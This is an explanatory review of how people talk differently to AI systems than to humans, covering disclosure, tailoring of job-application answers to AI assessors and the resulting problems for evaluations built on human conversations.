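# When people behave differently toward AI: checking and repairing evaluations built on human conversations

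## How an evaluation depends on human conversations

Conversational AI systems are programs that converse with people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Companies use them to answer customers, clinics to ask about symptoms, employers to hold first interviews and survey firms to question respondents. People used to do all of this work, and the organisations had ways of judging the conversations. They assessed the service, for instance whether the agent had understood the customer, or classified people by what they said, for instance as "urgent", "suitable for the post" or "probably depressed".

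Many of these ways of judging were developed when both participants were people. A human-conversation evaluation is a test, scoring rule or norm built from or validated on conversations between people. It transfers if it stays accurate when an AI replaces one of the people. Even a sound, unaltered evaluation can fail to transfer, because people may talk differently to a machine. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data used to develop an evaluation and the data it is later applied to. The shift is self-induced when deploying the system being evaluated causes it, as when customers start writing in fragments because a chatbot now answers them.

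### Where the human conversations come in

Recorded dialogues can serve directly as test items. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports that companies typically develop and evaluate their chatbots on old chats between customers and human agents. Zhang and Yu trained a model to recognise what a customer wants from the first message, using about 13,000 messages that customers had sent to human agents. They then tested it on 1,357 messages that customers had sent to chatbots. Under the usual practice, they would have tested it on more messages to human agents, and the score would have measured how well it understood customers writing to people rather than to a chatbot. A language model rated the messages to human agents 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than those to chatbots. Its ratings for informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity did not differ significantly.

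Scoring rules and norms also depend on human conversations, though less visibly. An interviewer's rating scale, the baseline for a survey question and the cut-off on a screening questionnaire are all used to interpret answers, and all were developed from answers people gave to other people. For example, a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, usually counts as a positive screen. That threshold is based on a comparison with interviews that mental health professionals held with patients. A chatbot that asks the same nine questions and applies the same threshold therefore relies on that comparison too.

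The newest way for an evaluation to depend on human conversations is through a simulated user, a language model that plays the person's part in a test conversation. Simulated users let developers run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone, but they have to be based on examples of how people talk, and those often come from conversations between people. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) describes a test for simulated patients that draws on the records of 150 real gastroenterology outpatients, including word-for-word conversations with their doctors. The language model receives the real doctor's question, and the real patient's answer counts as the correct one. A high score therefore means that the simulated patient answers the way patients answer doctors.

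The simulated customers in *TRACER* (2026) learned from dialogues between customers and merchants' service agents. One measure of their realism compares the share of them who give their contact details with the share of real customers who did. If customers are slower to give their phone number to a chatbot than to a person, a simulator that does well on this measure will be too forthcoming. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) notes that earlier simulators learned from collections such as MultiWOZ, in which people wrote both the customer's lines and the booking assistant's.

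### The label, the replies and the people

A conversation is a series of alternating turns. Let the history be everything that both sides have said so far. The person's next turn is then a draw from a probability distribution:

P(turn | history, partner)

We can model a person in a conversation by the probability of each thing they might say next, given the conversation so far and who they believe their partner is. Each reply from the partner becomes part of the conversation that shapes the person's next message. In the conversations behind an evaluation built on human data, the partner was a human, the earlier messages included a human's replies, and the people were those willing to talk to a human. All three can change when the partner is an AI.

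- The label effect is the change in a person's behaviour that comes from believing the partner is an AI, with the partner's replies held the same. It enters the formula through "partner".
- The reply effect is the change that comes from the AI's replies differing from those a person would have given. It enters through "history".
- The selection effect is the change that comes from different people agreeing to talk, or continuing to talk, when the partner is an AI. The formula for each individual can stay as it was, while the average runs over other individuals.

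To isolate the label effect, an experimenter keeps the source of the replies fixed and changes only what participants believe about it. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment of this kind, which Tey and colleagues ran with 1,261 people. Everybody talked to the same GPT-4 model, which the researchers introduced either as an AI or as a person called Alex. Those who believed they were talking to an AI wrote in a more demanding way and showed less positive feeling. Afterwards they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The model's replies also depend on the participant's earlier messages. If the label makes someone's first message curt, the same model may answer it differently, so over a long conversation the label effect includes these knock-on changes.

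The label effect and the reply effect can work in opposite directions. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025), online participants rated written answers to patients' questions. They rated a chatbot's answers as more empathic than physicians' answers, but they also gave higher empathy ratings to any answer they believed a physician had written. The highest ratings went to chatbot answers attributed to a physician. These participants only read the answers and took no part in the conversations, but a clinic that replaces its doctors with an openly labelled chatbot faces the same difficulty, because it changes both the label and the replies and observes only their combined effect.

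Comparisons of existing conversation records usually mix all three effects. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) examines 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 conversations between people. The ChatGPT users knew they were talking to an AI, received far longer replies, and had their own purposes. The human pairs were equals chatting about reading material that researchers had given them. Mitiaeva and Xiao recognise the problem, so they compare the two speakers within each collection and avoid comparing levels directly across collections. A raw difference between two such collections is a poor estimate of what would happen if one clinic or call centre replaced its staff with AI.

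A hypothetical example shows how the effects add up. Suppose 80% of a clinic's urgent patients mention a certain warning sign when they write to a doctor. If the clinic tells them an AI is reading, but a doctor still writes the replies, 71% mention it, a label effect of −9 percentage points. If the AI then writes the replies as well and asks more follow-up questions, the share rises to 75%, a reply effect of +4 points. If the clinic then lets patients choose whether to use the AI, the share among urgent patients who use it is 70%, a selection effect of −5 points. The total change is −9 + 4 − 5 = −10 points.

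The order of the steps doesn't change the total effect, but it can change how much of it is attributed to each step. If the clinic had first introduced the AI's replies under a doctor's name, the share might have gone from 80% to 81%, and then to 75% once patients learned that an AI wrote them. The label effect would then be −6 and the reply effect +1. Both breakdowns are correct. They differ because the label matters less in this clinic when the replies are the AI's, so anyone who reports a label effect should also report whose replies the participants received.

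### A change in the mix and a change in meaning

The three effects concern the cause of a shift, but to repair an evaluation, its owner also has to know what form the shift takes. Let x be an input, such as a symptom report, and y the truth the evaluation is meant to recover, such as whether the patient needs urgent care. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so P(x) changes, but each input still goes with the same truth as often as before. In concept shift, what an input means changes, so P(y | x) changes because the same words now come from people in a different condition.

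In the clinic example, again with invented figures, a triage rule sorts patients by how soon they need care. The rule catches 95% of urgent cases when the report mentions the warning sign and 20% when it does not. Its sensitivity, the share of all urgent cases it catches, therefore depends on how often reports of urgent cases mention the sign.

| Per 1,000 urgent cases (invented) | Reports to doctors | Reports to an AI |
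|---|---|---|
| Mention the warning sign | 800 | 700 |
| Caught among these (95%) | 760 | 665 |
| Leave the sign out | 200 | 300 |
| Caught among these (20%) | 40 | 60 |
| Caught in total | 800 | 725 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72.5% |

The clinic now misses 275 of every thousand urgent patients, up from 200, even though the rule is the same and works as well as before on both reports that mention the sign and reports that don't. If m is the share of urgent patients who mention the sign, sensitivity is 0.20 + 0.75m, so it falls by 7.5 percentage points for every ten-point fall in m.

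Among urgent patients, only the mix has changed, meaning the shares who do and don't mention the sign. The correct verdict for all of them is still "urgent", whatever they write. The repair is comparatively easy. Someone has to find out what share of urgent patients now mention the sign, and can then put that share into the formula with the old catch rates. The clinic can also address the cause by having the AI ask about the sign directly.

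A change in what a phrase means takes more work to repair. Suppose 5 in 100 patients who wrote "some discomfort in my chest" to a doctor turned out to be urgent, so the rule ranks the phrase low. If people play down serious pain when they write to a machine, 15 in 100 patients who use the same phrase might be urgent. Rearranging the old cases won't reveal this, because they only show how often the phrase came from urgent patients when people wrote to a doctor. The clinic needs new reports, each with a confirmed diagnosis.

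A customer's style can also mean something different with a chatbot than with a person. Zhang and Yu found that customers were less polite to chatbots than to people but expressed emotion about as strongly. A scoring rule trained on chats between people to treat bluntness as a sign of annoyance would then mislabel customers as annoyed when they are only being brief with a chatbot.

The two kinds of shift can be easy to confuse, as in the triage example. Suppose the 1,000 urgent patients are among 10,000 patients in total, and 900 of the 9,000 non-urgent patients mention the sign whether a doctor or the AI is reading. Urgent patients then write 200 of the 8,300 reports to doctors that leave out the sign (2.4%), and 300 of the 8,400 such reports to the AI (3.6%). Across all patients, therefore, what leaving out the sign implies about urgency has changed.

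An analyst who did not know which patients talking to the AI were urgent might mistake the shift for a change in the mix of cases. They might then reweight the old cases to match the new overall share of reports that mention the sign, which fell only from 17% to 16%. This would give an estimated sensitivity of about 79%, but the true figure is 72.5%. For a more accurate estimate, the analyst would need to know which patients were urgent, at least for a sample.

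### The view that people treat computers as people

All this would matter little if people behaved toward machines as they do toward each other. An influential school of research, which its founders Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves called "computers are social actors", held that they do. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) described people's dealings with computers and other media as "fundamentally social and natural, just like interactions in real life". Reeves and Nass thought people respond this way automatically, because human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially. In their account, a machine that gives social signals triggers the same responses, even in people who know it is a machine. If they are right, the label effect should be small, and an evaluation built on human conversations should transfer as long as the AI's replies are good enough.

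The evidence came from a simple method. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) describes the method but disputes the conclusion. Researchers took a well-established finding about how people treat each other, replaced one person with a computer, and reran the experiment to see whether the result held. The best-known case, from 1994, concerned politeness. People tend to be kind when they have to tell someone face to face how well that person has done. In the experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same machine gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5 on the study's index. *Mobile Health Interventions* (2019) reports that when participants were asked about it afterwards, they denied having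 been polite to a computer.

Each group had ten people. Almost thirty years later, Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same machine and the other one. Heyselaar suggests that the original effect depended on novelty. Indirect replications fit this explanation. Several that found the effect used technology that was new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, while studies of a text chatbot in 2003 and of robots in 2021 did not find it.

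The failed replication is not fully conclusive. Participants today may assume that all computers share their data, in which case they could have been polite on both machines. Politeness is also only one of the social rules that Nass and Reeves studied.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that people might respond socially to a fluent chatbot even though they no longer do so to a desktop computer, because chatbots are still an emerging technology and give much richer social signals. Some results support this view. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot joined online debates with or without an AI label, and the label made no detectable difference to how many distinct arguments people put forward.

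Other results count against it, including Nass's own later finding that a label can matter. In *Source orientation in human computer interaction* (2000), Sundar and Nass gave all participants an identical session at a computer, and those who believed they were dealing with the computer responded differently from those who believed they were dealing with its programmers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked 2,658 people what counts as acceptable conduct in two economic games. Participants did not apply the same norms to a language model as to a human, and found it more acceptable to turn down a generous offer when it came from a model. The questions were about norms, though, and people do not always act on the norms they state.

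*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far. It covers 162 studies, 146 of which could be pooled. In each study, people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed the task equally well. This matching removes much of the reply effect, so the results are closer to a label effect. The table gives some of the averages in standard deviations. A negative figure means people showed less of the response toward an agent than toward a human.

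| Response | Average difference | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping and sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Performance on the task | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
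| Disclosure of personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

Nass and Reeves were therefore right about some responses and wrong about others. An evaluation that depends on people's generosity, guilt or opinions of their partner may be unreliable when the partner is an AI, while one that depends on how well people perform a task is more likely to transfer. However, the pooled studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so many of their agents were much simpler than current chatbots.

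An average near zero also offers only limited reassurance. The interval for disclosure reaches down to −0.16 standard deviations. By the usual conversion to odds, a shift that large would lower the share of urgent patients who mention the warning sign from 80% to about 75%, and the sensitivity of the invented triage rule from 80% to about 76%. The average also covers very different situations. In a medical triage experiment, *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions* (Reis and colleagues, 2026) found that people who believed an AI would read their symptom reports gave poorer ones.

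## What people tell an AI and what they leave out

Experiments have found both that people admit more to a machine and that they tell it less. An average difference in disclosure close to zero is therefore little help to someone running a single service, and the owner of an evaluation should first forecast which way people's answers will move there. If patients admit more symptoms to a chatbot than to a nurse, a depression questionnaire with an unchanged cut-off will flag more of them. If they write shorter symptom reports, a triage rule may miss more urgent cases.

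Disclosure means actually telling a conversation partner personal or relevant facts. Saying that you would reveal such facts is only stated willingness, which is all that some of the best-known studies measured.

### Reasons to say more and reasons to say less

The main reason to expect people to tell an AI more is that they worry less about being judged. Someone who drinks heavily or has run up debts may play this down when talking to another person. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to whoever is asking.

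*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between two things that inhibit people, the presence of another person and the belief that someone is judging their answers at that moment. Removing the belief may be enough to reduce the inhibition. The paper cites a survey technique in which respondents write their answers on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. The interviewer stays in the room but doesn't see the answers, and people respond more honestly. An AI interviewer could have the same effect, provided people think no human is following the conversation.

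People also have reasons to tell an AI less. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) gives Reis and colleagues' suggested explanations for the poorer symptom reports in their triage experiment. Many people assume that an AI only matches their case to standard patterns and can't take in what is particular about it. Psychologists call this concern "uniqueness neglect", and someone who has it may see little point in describing an unusual pain carefully. Doubts about the AI's competence and worries about privacy could also lead people to leave details out. A full account also takes effort to write, and a patient may feel they owe one to a doctor but not to a program.

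Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured several of these expectations. They asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and to rate an AI and a human as listeners. On average, participants expected the human to be more judgmental (an effect size of 0.71) but also more supportive (0.43). They thought the AI slightly more likely to keep what they said confidential (0.17), so people do not always see privacy as a drawback of AI.

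These averages combine two groups with different preferences. About a third of the participants would rather have talked to a human. They expected no more judgement from the human than from the AI, and they trusted the human more with private information. The same chatbot can therefore put some people at ease and make others wary. If a clinic lets patients choose, the chatbot will mostly get the patients who are comfortable with it, so it may seem better at getting people to open up than it would if every patient used it.

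### Experiments in which people were more open with a machine

For their experiment, Gratch and Lucas's team recruited 239 adults to talk with a virtual interviewer, an animated figure on a screen that asked questions aloud, such as how easily they slept. The researchers told some participants that the figure ran on artificial intelligence. They told others that it was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in the next room could see and hear them. In both groups, software ran some of the interviews and a human operator ran the rest.

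Participants who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person was operating it (16.5 against 18.6). The paper gives this difference as 0.75 standard deviations, but its means and standard errors imply about 0.4. Participants who believed the interviewer was automated also scored lower on a questionnaire about presenting oneself favourably (56.3 against 59.8). Whether software or a person was really in control made no detectable difference to either score, but the replies can't have differed much, because the operator and the software chose from the same library of questions and responses.

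The evidence for this result is weaker than its fame suggests. The analysis covers only 154 of the 239 people. Those left out included everyone who did not believe what the researchers had told them, so the two groups were no longer strictly random. The questionnaires recorded how people felt about disclosing, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of what people disclosed.

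News coverage lost this distinction. In *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, Hatmaker wrote that people are far more likely to confide intimate details to a virtual human than to a real one, although everyone in the study talked to a virtual one. Hatmaker was describing a journal article by researchers at the same university. That study also started with 239 people, so the two papers probably describe one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence.

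In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) analyzed the answers that 634 iPhone users gave to the same 32 questions from American social surveys. They randomly assigned people to a human or an automated interviewer, and to speaking or texting. Fifteen of the questions had answers that people might find embarrassing. The researchers counted how often respondents gave one of the least flattering answers, such as never attending religious services or having a number of sexual partners in the top tenth.

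Respondents gave embarrassing answers more often to the automated interviewer. The paper's test statistic implies a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Respondents also gave such answers more often by text than by voice, and the two effects were independent. Schober and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true, but relied on earlier evidence that the more embarrassing answer to a survey question is more often the honest one.

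The automated interviewer also had a lower completion rate, with 43% of those invited finishing the interview, compared with 60% for the human interviewer. There may therefore be a selection effect, in which the people willing to talk to a machine were already more open.

The researchers tested part of this explanation. Fifty-one people started with the automated interviewer but gave up. To account for the whole difference, these people would have had to give an average of only 0.05 unflattering answers each, compared with 2.91 among those who finished, which is implausible. The calculation does not cover people who never started. The researchers could compare only the demographics of those who took part, which did not differ reliably between the groups.

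In *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, Vereckey reports on a more recent experiment by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. Participants described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to either a human or an AI adviser, and the researchers paid them more for revealing more. Two reviewers then scored how directly each person admitted the cause, how much detail they gave and whether they justified their behaviour. People justified their behaviour to the human 33% of the time and to the AI 15%.

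Vereckey reports a difference only in justifications, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people felt less need to defend themselves than that they revealed more. Paying people for detail may also have hidden any tendency to make less effort for the AI.

Even so, a drop in justifications can distort an evaluation. Suppose a debt charity scores excuses as a sign that a client is avoiding responsibility. Clients would then score as more responsible when they wrote to an AI, even though they had changed only their audience.

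### Experiments in which people told a machine less

Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write symptom reports about an unusual headache and a flu-like illness. They led participants to believe that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, about 10% shorter than the 255.6 for the doctor. They were also less suitable for judging how urgently the person needed care. Participants wrote the reports as an exercise, but the effect also appeared among those who had the symptoms at the time.

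The gap in average length is about 27 characters, the length of "and it started this morning". For a severe headache, a detail like that can change the assessment. But the average doesn't show which details people left out. To find out, a clinic would have to list the facts its triage rule depends on, such as when the pain began, and count how many reports include each one.

A much smaller experiment points the same way. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. The chatbots asked about ordinary personal matters, such as work, health, social life and goals. People wrote longer answers to Sam and felt they had disclosed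 more.

Most participants suspected that Sam was also a chatbot, so believing that the partner was human can't fully explain the difference. A human name and introduction seem to have affected even people who doubted them. Participants also interacted with both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

The answers to D12 were shorter but expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative. An evaluator who measured openness by word count would have concluded that people were more guarded with D12, while one who measured it by emotional expression would have concluded that they were more open.

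### What people say they would tell an AI

Studies of stated willingness disagree even more. In the first experiment by So, Sussman and Yang, 965 people considered a hypothetical problem, such as a large credit card debt. For some the cause was unavoidable medical bills, and for others it was frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing. In a second experiment, 744 people were more likely to choose the AI when the problem was more embarrassing or the AI was more competent.

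Participants in Shi and colleagues' research also rated their willingness to share the emotional experience about half a standard deviation higher with the AI than with a human. When given a choice, between 63% and 76% of participants in each of the three studies picked the AI.

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found no preference for disclosing to a chatbot. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor texting or a chatbot. The conversation was identical each time and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor texting and 3.85 for the chatbot. Participants did not feel significantly less inhibited with the chatbot either.

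Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose sensitive health information to chatbots than to humans. Their data support this when the human is a doctor seen in person, but that comparison changes both the partner and the medium. A doctor who texts is the fairer comparison, and the difference in that case was 0.37 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from −0.09 to 0.83).

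Many participants also seem to have thought the texting doctor was a machine. When asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they had chatted with a machine, those with the texting doctor averaged 5.12 and those with the chatbot 5.92. If both groups mostly thought they were chatting with a machine, we can't learn much about the label effect by comparing them.

These studies probably disagree partly because they compared the AI with different kinds of people. Shi and colleagues used a stranger, while Alsaad and colleagues used a doctor. In a 28-day study, also by Shi and colleagues, more people initially preferred a human for personal matters. They suggest that participants may have been thinking of a friend or therapist, because the question did not specify a stranger. Someone planning to replace a nurse with an AI should therefore look for studies that compare the AI with a nurse, or at least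 with a health professional.

Even a well-designed study of people's willingness to talk to an AI may not predict how much they tell it. For example, a patient might prefer a chatbot because it is less awkward, but then write only two lines.

### Does embarrassment explain the difference?

These results might be consistent if people admit embarrassing facts more readily to a machine but give it less of the detail that takes effort to provide. A survey respondent would then admit more drinking to a machine than to a person, and a patient with a headache would write the machine a shorter report.

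Researchers have studied what people tell computers for longer than what they leave out. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclosed more on computers than with traditional methods, especially when the information was illegal, unethical or stigmatised. The survey by Schober and colleagues is consistent with this, at least in its overall results.

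The study's results for individual questions suggest that fear of judgement may not be the whole explanation. Respondents gave the automated interviewer reliably more unflattering answers about drinking frequency, religious attendance and newspaper reading, but not about their number of sexual partners. Yet they took longer to answer the questions on sexual behaviour and orientation, which the researchers attributed to the sensitivity of those questions. Fear of judgement alone should have made the difference clearest there. Results for single questions are noisy, so this is only a modest objection.

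Alsaad and colleagues' experiment is a more direct counterexample. Few questions carry more stigma than one about hearing voices, and the chatbot did not make participants more willing to answer, although they only imagined the conversation. A patient who admits to hearing voices may also fear consequences such as a diagnosis or a record that others can read, and a non-judgmental machine does not remove those consequences.

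The second half of the claim, that people give an AI less of the detail that takes effort, rests mainly on Reis and colleagues' experiment, with some support from Warren-Smith and Laban's. The survey by Schober and colleagues does not fit it. Some questions asked for numbers, such as how many songs respondents had on their phones. People who don't want to count tend to give round figures, but respondents did this no more often with the automated interviewer than with a human. They were also no more likely to give the same answer to a whole series of questions. However, these answers needed only a letter or a number, and people may be willing to look up a figure for a machine but not to write it a full paragraph.

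The drop in justifications that So, Sussman and Yang found may mean that people felt less judged by the AI, or that they didn't bother to explain themselves to it.

Zhou and colleagues found a near-zero average, which doesn't show whether the topic matters either. It could mean that more disclosure on embarrassing topics and less on effortful ones cancel out, or that there is no effect at all. They did not test whether the topic mattered, because the 21 results they pooled did not vary significantly more than chance would predict. But with only nine studies, a test for extra variation can easily miss it.

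*Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites another null result from controlled comparisons, in which people chose much the same topics whether they talked to a human, a humanoid robot or a voice-only agent. This leaves open how much they said about each topic.

Another null result often cited in this debate comes from Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018). *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that disclosing to a chatbot can produce emotional and relational responses comparable to those from disclosing to a person. The result therefore concerns how people respond after disclosing, and an evaluation that depends on how much they disclose can't rely on it.

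A proper test would vary the partner, the embarrassment and the effort in one experiment. Participants would report either an embarrassing symptom or an ordinary one, by ticking a box or in their own words, to what they believed was an AI or a doctor. None of the experiments described here did this. Until someone does, the idea is a reasonable basis for a forecast, more so for brief admissions in surveys than for symptoms with serious consequences.

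### How the AI's replies change what people reveal

Participants in Reis and colleagues' experiment wrote a single report and received no answer, so the result shows only the effect of labeling the recipient as an AI. A real chatbot can ask for missing details. The researchers recommend that developers have chatbots do this and show users examples of good descriptions. Both measures could make up for the lost detail, but the experiment did not test them, so a clinic that adopts them should check whether the reports improve.

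The tone of an AI's replies can also affect how much people disclose. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* cites research in which people disclosed more to empathetic agents built on language models than to factual ones. A study of a terse chatbot may therefore underestimate how much people would tell a warm one.

What people disclose also changes how the AI replies. Kwok and colleagues gave simulated users different histories, some with early emotional confessions and some without, and compared the AI's replies to later messages that were equally personal. The history affected how readily the AI accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. Most of the differences that appeared after a confession were smaller but still detectable four superficial messages later.

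What people disclose to an AI matters to anyone who scores its replies, even if they aren't studying disclosure. Suppose a company tests a support chatbot on conversations in which people opened up to human counsellors. If real users confide less in the chatbot, it may treat their views differently than it did in the test.

AI systems now conduct whole interviews, which produces much more material on what people tell them. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used an AI to interview 571 people in Germany about migration policy, by voice, by text or by whichever of the two the respondent chose. The interviews brought out arguments and ways of thinking that a long, standard questionnaire did not capture. People with similar positions on the questionnaire sometimes had quite different reasons for them.

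Every participant talked to an AI, so the study can't show whether they would have told a human more or less. Comparing the interviews with the questionnaire doesn't help, because the interviews were open-ended and the questionnaire had fixed answers. To find out whether people answer an AI differently, researchers need to randomly assign them to an AI or a human interviewer and use the same questions for both groups.

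Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier studies that did compare AI and human interviewers. The AI performed about as well as student interviewers but collected less rich material than experts did, so the result of such a comparison depends on the skill of the human interviewers as well as on the AI.

What people tell an AI also depends on the model version. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with instructions they had developed for the older GPT-4o, it asked too many follow-up questions and the interviews became far too long. They kept GPT-4o. If they had switched halfway through, the amount people said might have changed because of the model rather than the respondents.

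### Forecasting the change

Three features of a conversation help predict what people will tell an AI and what they will leave out: how embarrassing the topic is, what is at stake for the person, and how much effort a good answer takes. High stakes make the prediction less certain because people may have practical reasons to slant their answers, as when job applicants exaggerate.

When a topic is both embarrassing and laborious to describe, it is safer to forecast separately whether people will mention it and how much detail they will give. Patients asking about sexual health might mention a symptom more readily to a chatbot than to a person, but describe it more briefly. A rule that depends on whether they mention the symptom would then catch more cases, while one that depends on the details might catch fewer.

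The table applies this to six situations, comparing an AI in each with a human doing the same job. The classification of stakes and effort is approximate.

| Topic | Stakes | Effort | Forecast with an AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly embarrassing habits, such as drinking | Low (research survey) | Low | More admissions, by about 0.2 standard deviations | Fairly good: random assignment and real answers (Schober and colleagues) |
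| Neutral facts, such as the number of apps on a phone | Low | Low | Little change in precision | Fairly good, from the same survey |
| Everyday matters, such as work and goals | Low | Medium | Somewhat shorter answers | Weak: 22 people (Dolan) |
| An embarrassing money or computer problem | Medium | High | Fewer justifications; change in detail unclear | Moderate: real problems, but payment for detail (Vereckey) |
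| Ordinary symptoms, such as a headache | High | High | Reports about 10% shorter and less useful for triage | Moderate: 500 people, but written as an exercise (University of Würzburg) |
| Stigmatised symptoms, such as hearing voices | High | Medium | Unclear; a fall is possible | Weak: stated willingness only (Alsaad and colleagues) |

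## How people tailor their answers to an AI assessor

When an AI helps decide who gets a job or a bonus, people have a reason to work out what it rewards and shape their answers to fit. This gaming doesn't require lying. An applicant who is careful in some situations and spontaneous in others may talk only about the careful side.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) draws on earlier research for two conditions under which people tailor their answers. People must know, or think they know, what the assessor looks at, and they must feel able to predict what it will rate highly. Neither belief has to be true, because applicants who are wrong about what an AI rates highly will still act on that belief. Their answers can therefore change even if the employer scores them the same way as before.

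Employers can't prevent this by keeping quiet about the AI. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a game-based hiring test from Equalture. Equalture had not told them who or what would assess them. On average, the applicants suspected an algorithm more than a human, and those with stronger suspicions of an algorithm reported adjusting their behaviour more. The correlation was weak (0.12), and it doesn't show that the suspicion caused the adjustment.

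### The belief that an AI rewards analytical people

Goergen and colleagues ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants to test whether being assessed by an AI causes people to describe themselves differently. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. The researchers told some that an AI would assess how they approached an unspecified task and told others that a person would. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

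The effect was 0.30 standard deviations in a representative American sample and between 0.22 and 0.72 in four replications. It was 0.25 among 278 freelancers who applied for a real job as an event planner, although the researchers could not guarantee that these applicants were randomly assigned.

In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, knowing that a place in a research pool depended on their ranking. Adding up the positions of the analytical attributes gives a score between 10, if they take the top four places, and 26, if they take the bottom four. The median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. The effect is small, but participants had something to gain from their answers.

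Goergen and colleagues propose that people give more analytical answers because of a common belief that AI cares about logic and overlooks intuition. In the college study, participants thought the AI would put more weight on analytical qualities than a human would (5.79 versus 4.19 out of 7). Statistically, this belief accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in analytical answers. That doesn't establish that the belief caused the increase, since people who see themselves as analytical may also assume that an AI shares their priorities.

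Two further experiments tried to change this belief. In one, some participants first wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and then presented themselves as no more analytical than people who expected a human. In the other, participants wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than the human group. About one in five people quit when asked to do the writing, compared with about one in thirty in the other groups, so the groups were no longer fully comparable. Even so, the reversal is hard to explain unless people were responding to what they thought the algorithm would favor.

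In another study, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. Some faced a different assessor the second time, and some had no assessor the first time. The average first-round score for analytical style was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI. People therefore adjust their answers for humans too, so a norm based on human interviews already includes some tailored answers.

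Goergen and colleagues then calculated that if an employer hired everyone scoring above 6, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns. The figure includes changes in one direction only, and some of these must be ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely give identical answers twice. Real hiring decisions also depend on much more than one questionnaire, so the result does not mean that an AI would change 27% of them.

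Many employers use an AI for the first stages of assessment and leave the final decision to a person. When the researchers described this arrangement to participants, their answers fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone.

### Embellishment in recorded interviews

Emphasising one's analytical side is a mild form of tailoring. *From Opacity to Transparency* (Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines outright fabrication in one-way video interviews, where applicants record answers to set questions without a live interviewer.

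In the first experiment, 466 people recorded video interviews for a fictitious management job. The researchers told one group that a human would evaluate the videos and two groups that an AI would. They also told one of the AI groups how the AI would evaluate them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which they had told fictional stories, invented accomplishments or borrowed other people's experiences.

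Those who expected an AI and received no explanation scored 0.45 points higher for invention than those who expected a human. They also did less to promote themselves honestly, such as by pointing out relevant experience, and felt more stressed. The group that received the explanation did not differ detectably from the group that expected a human on any of these measures.

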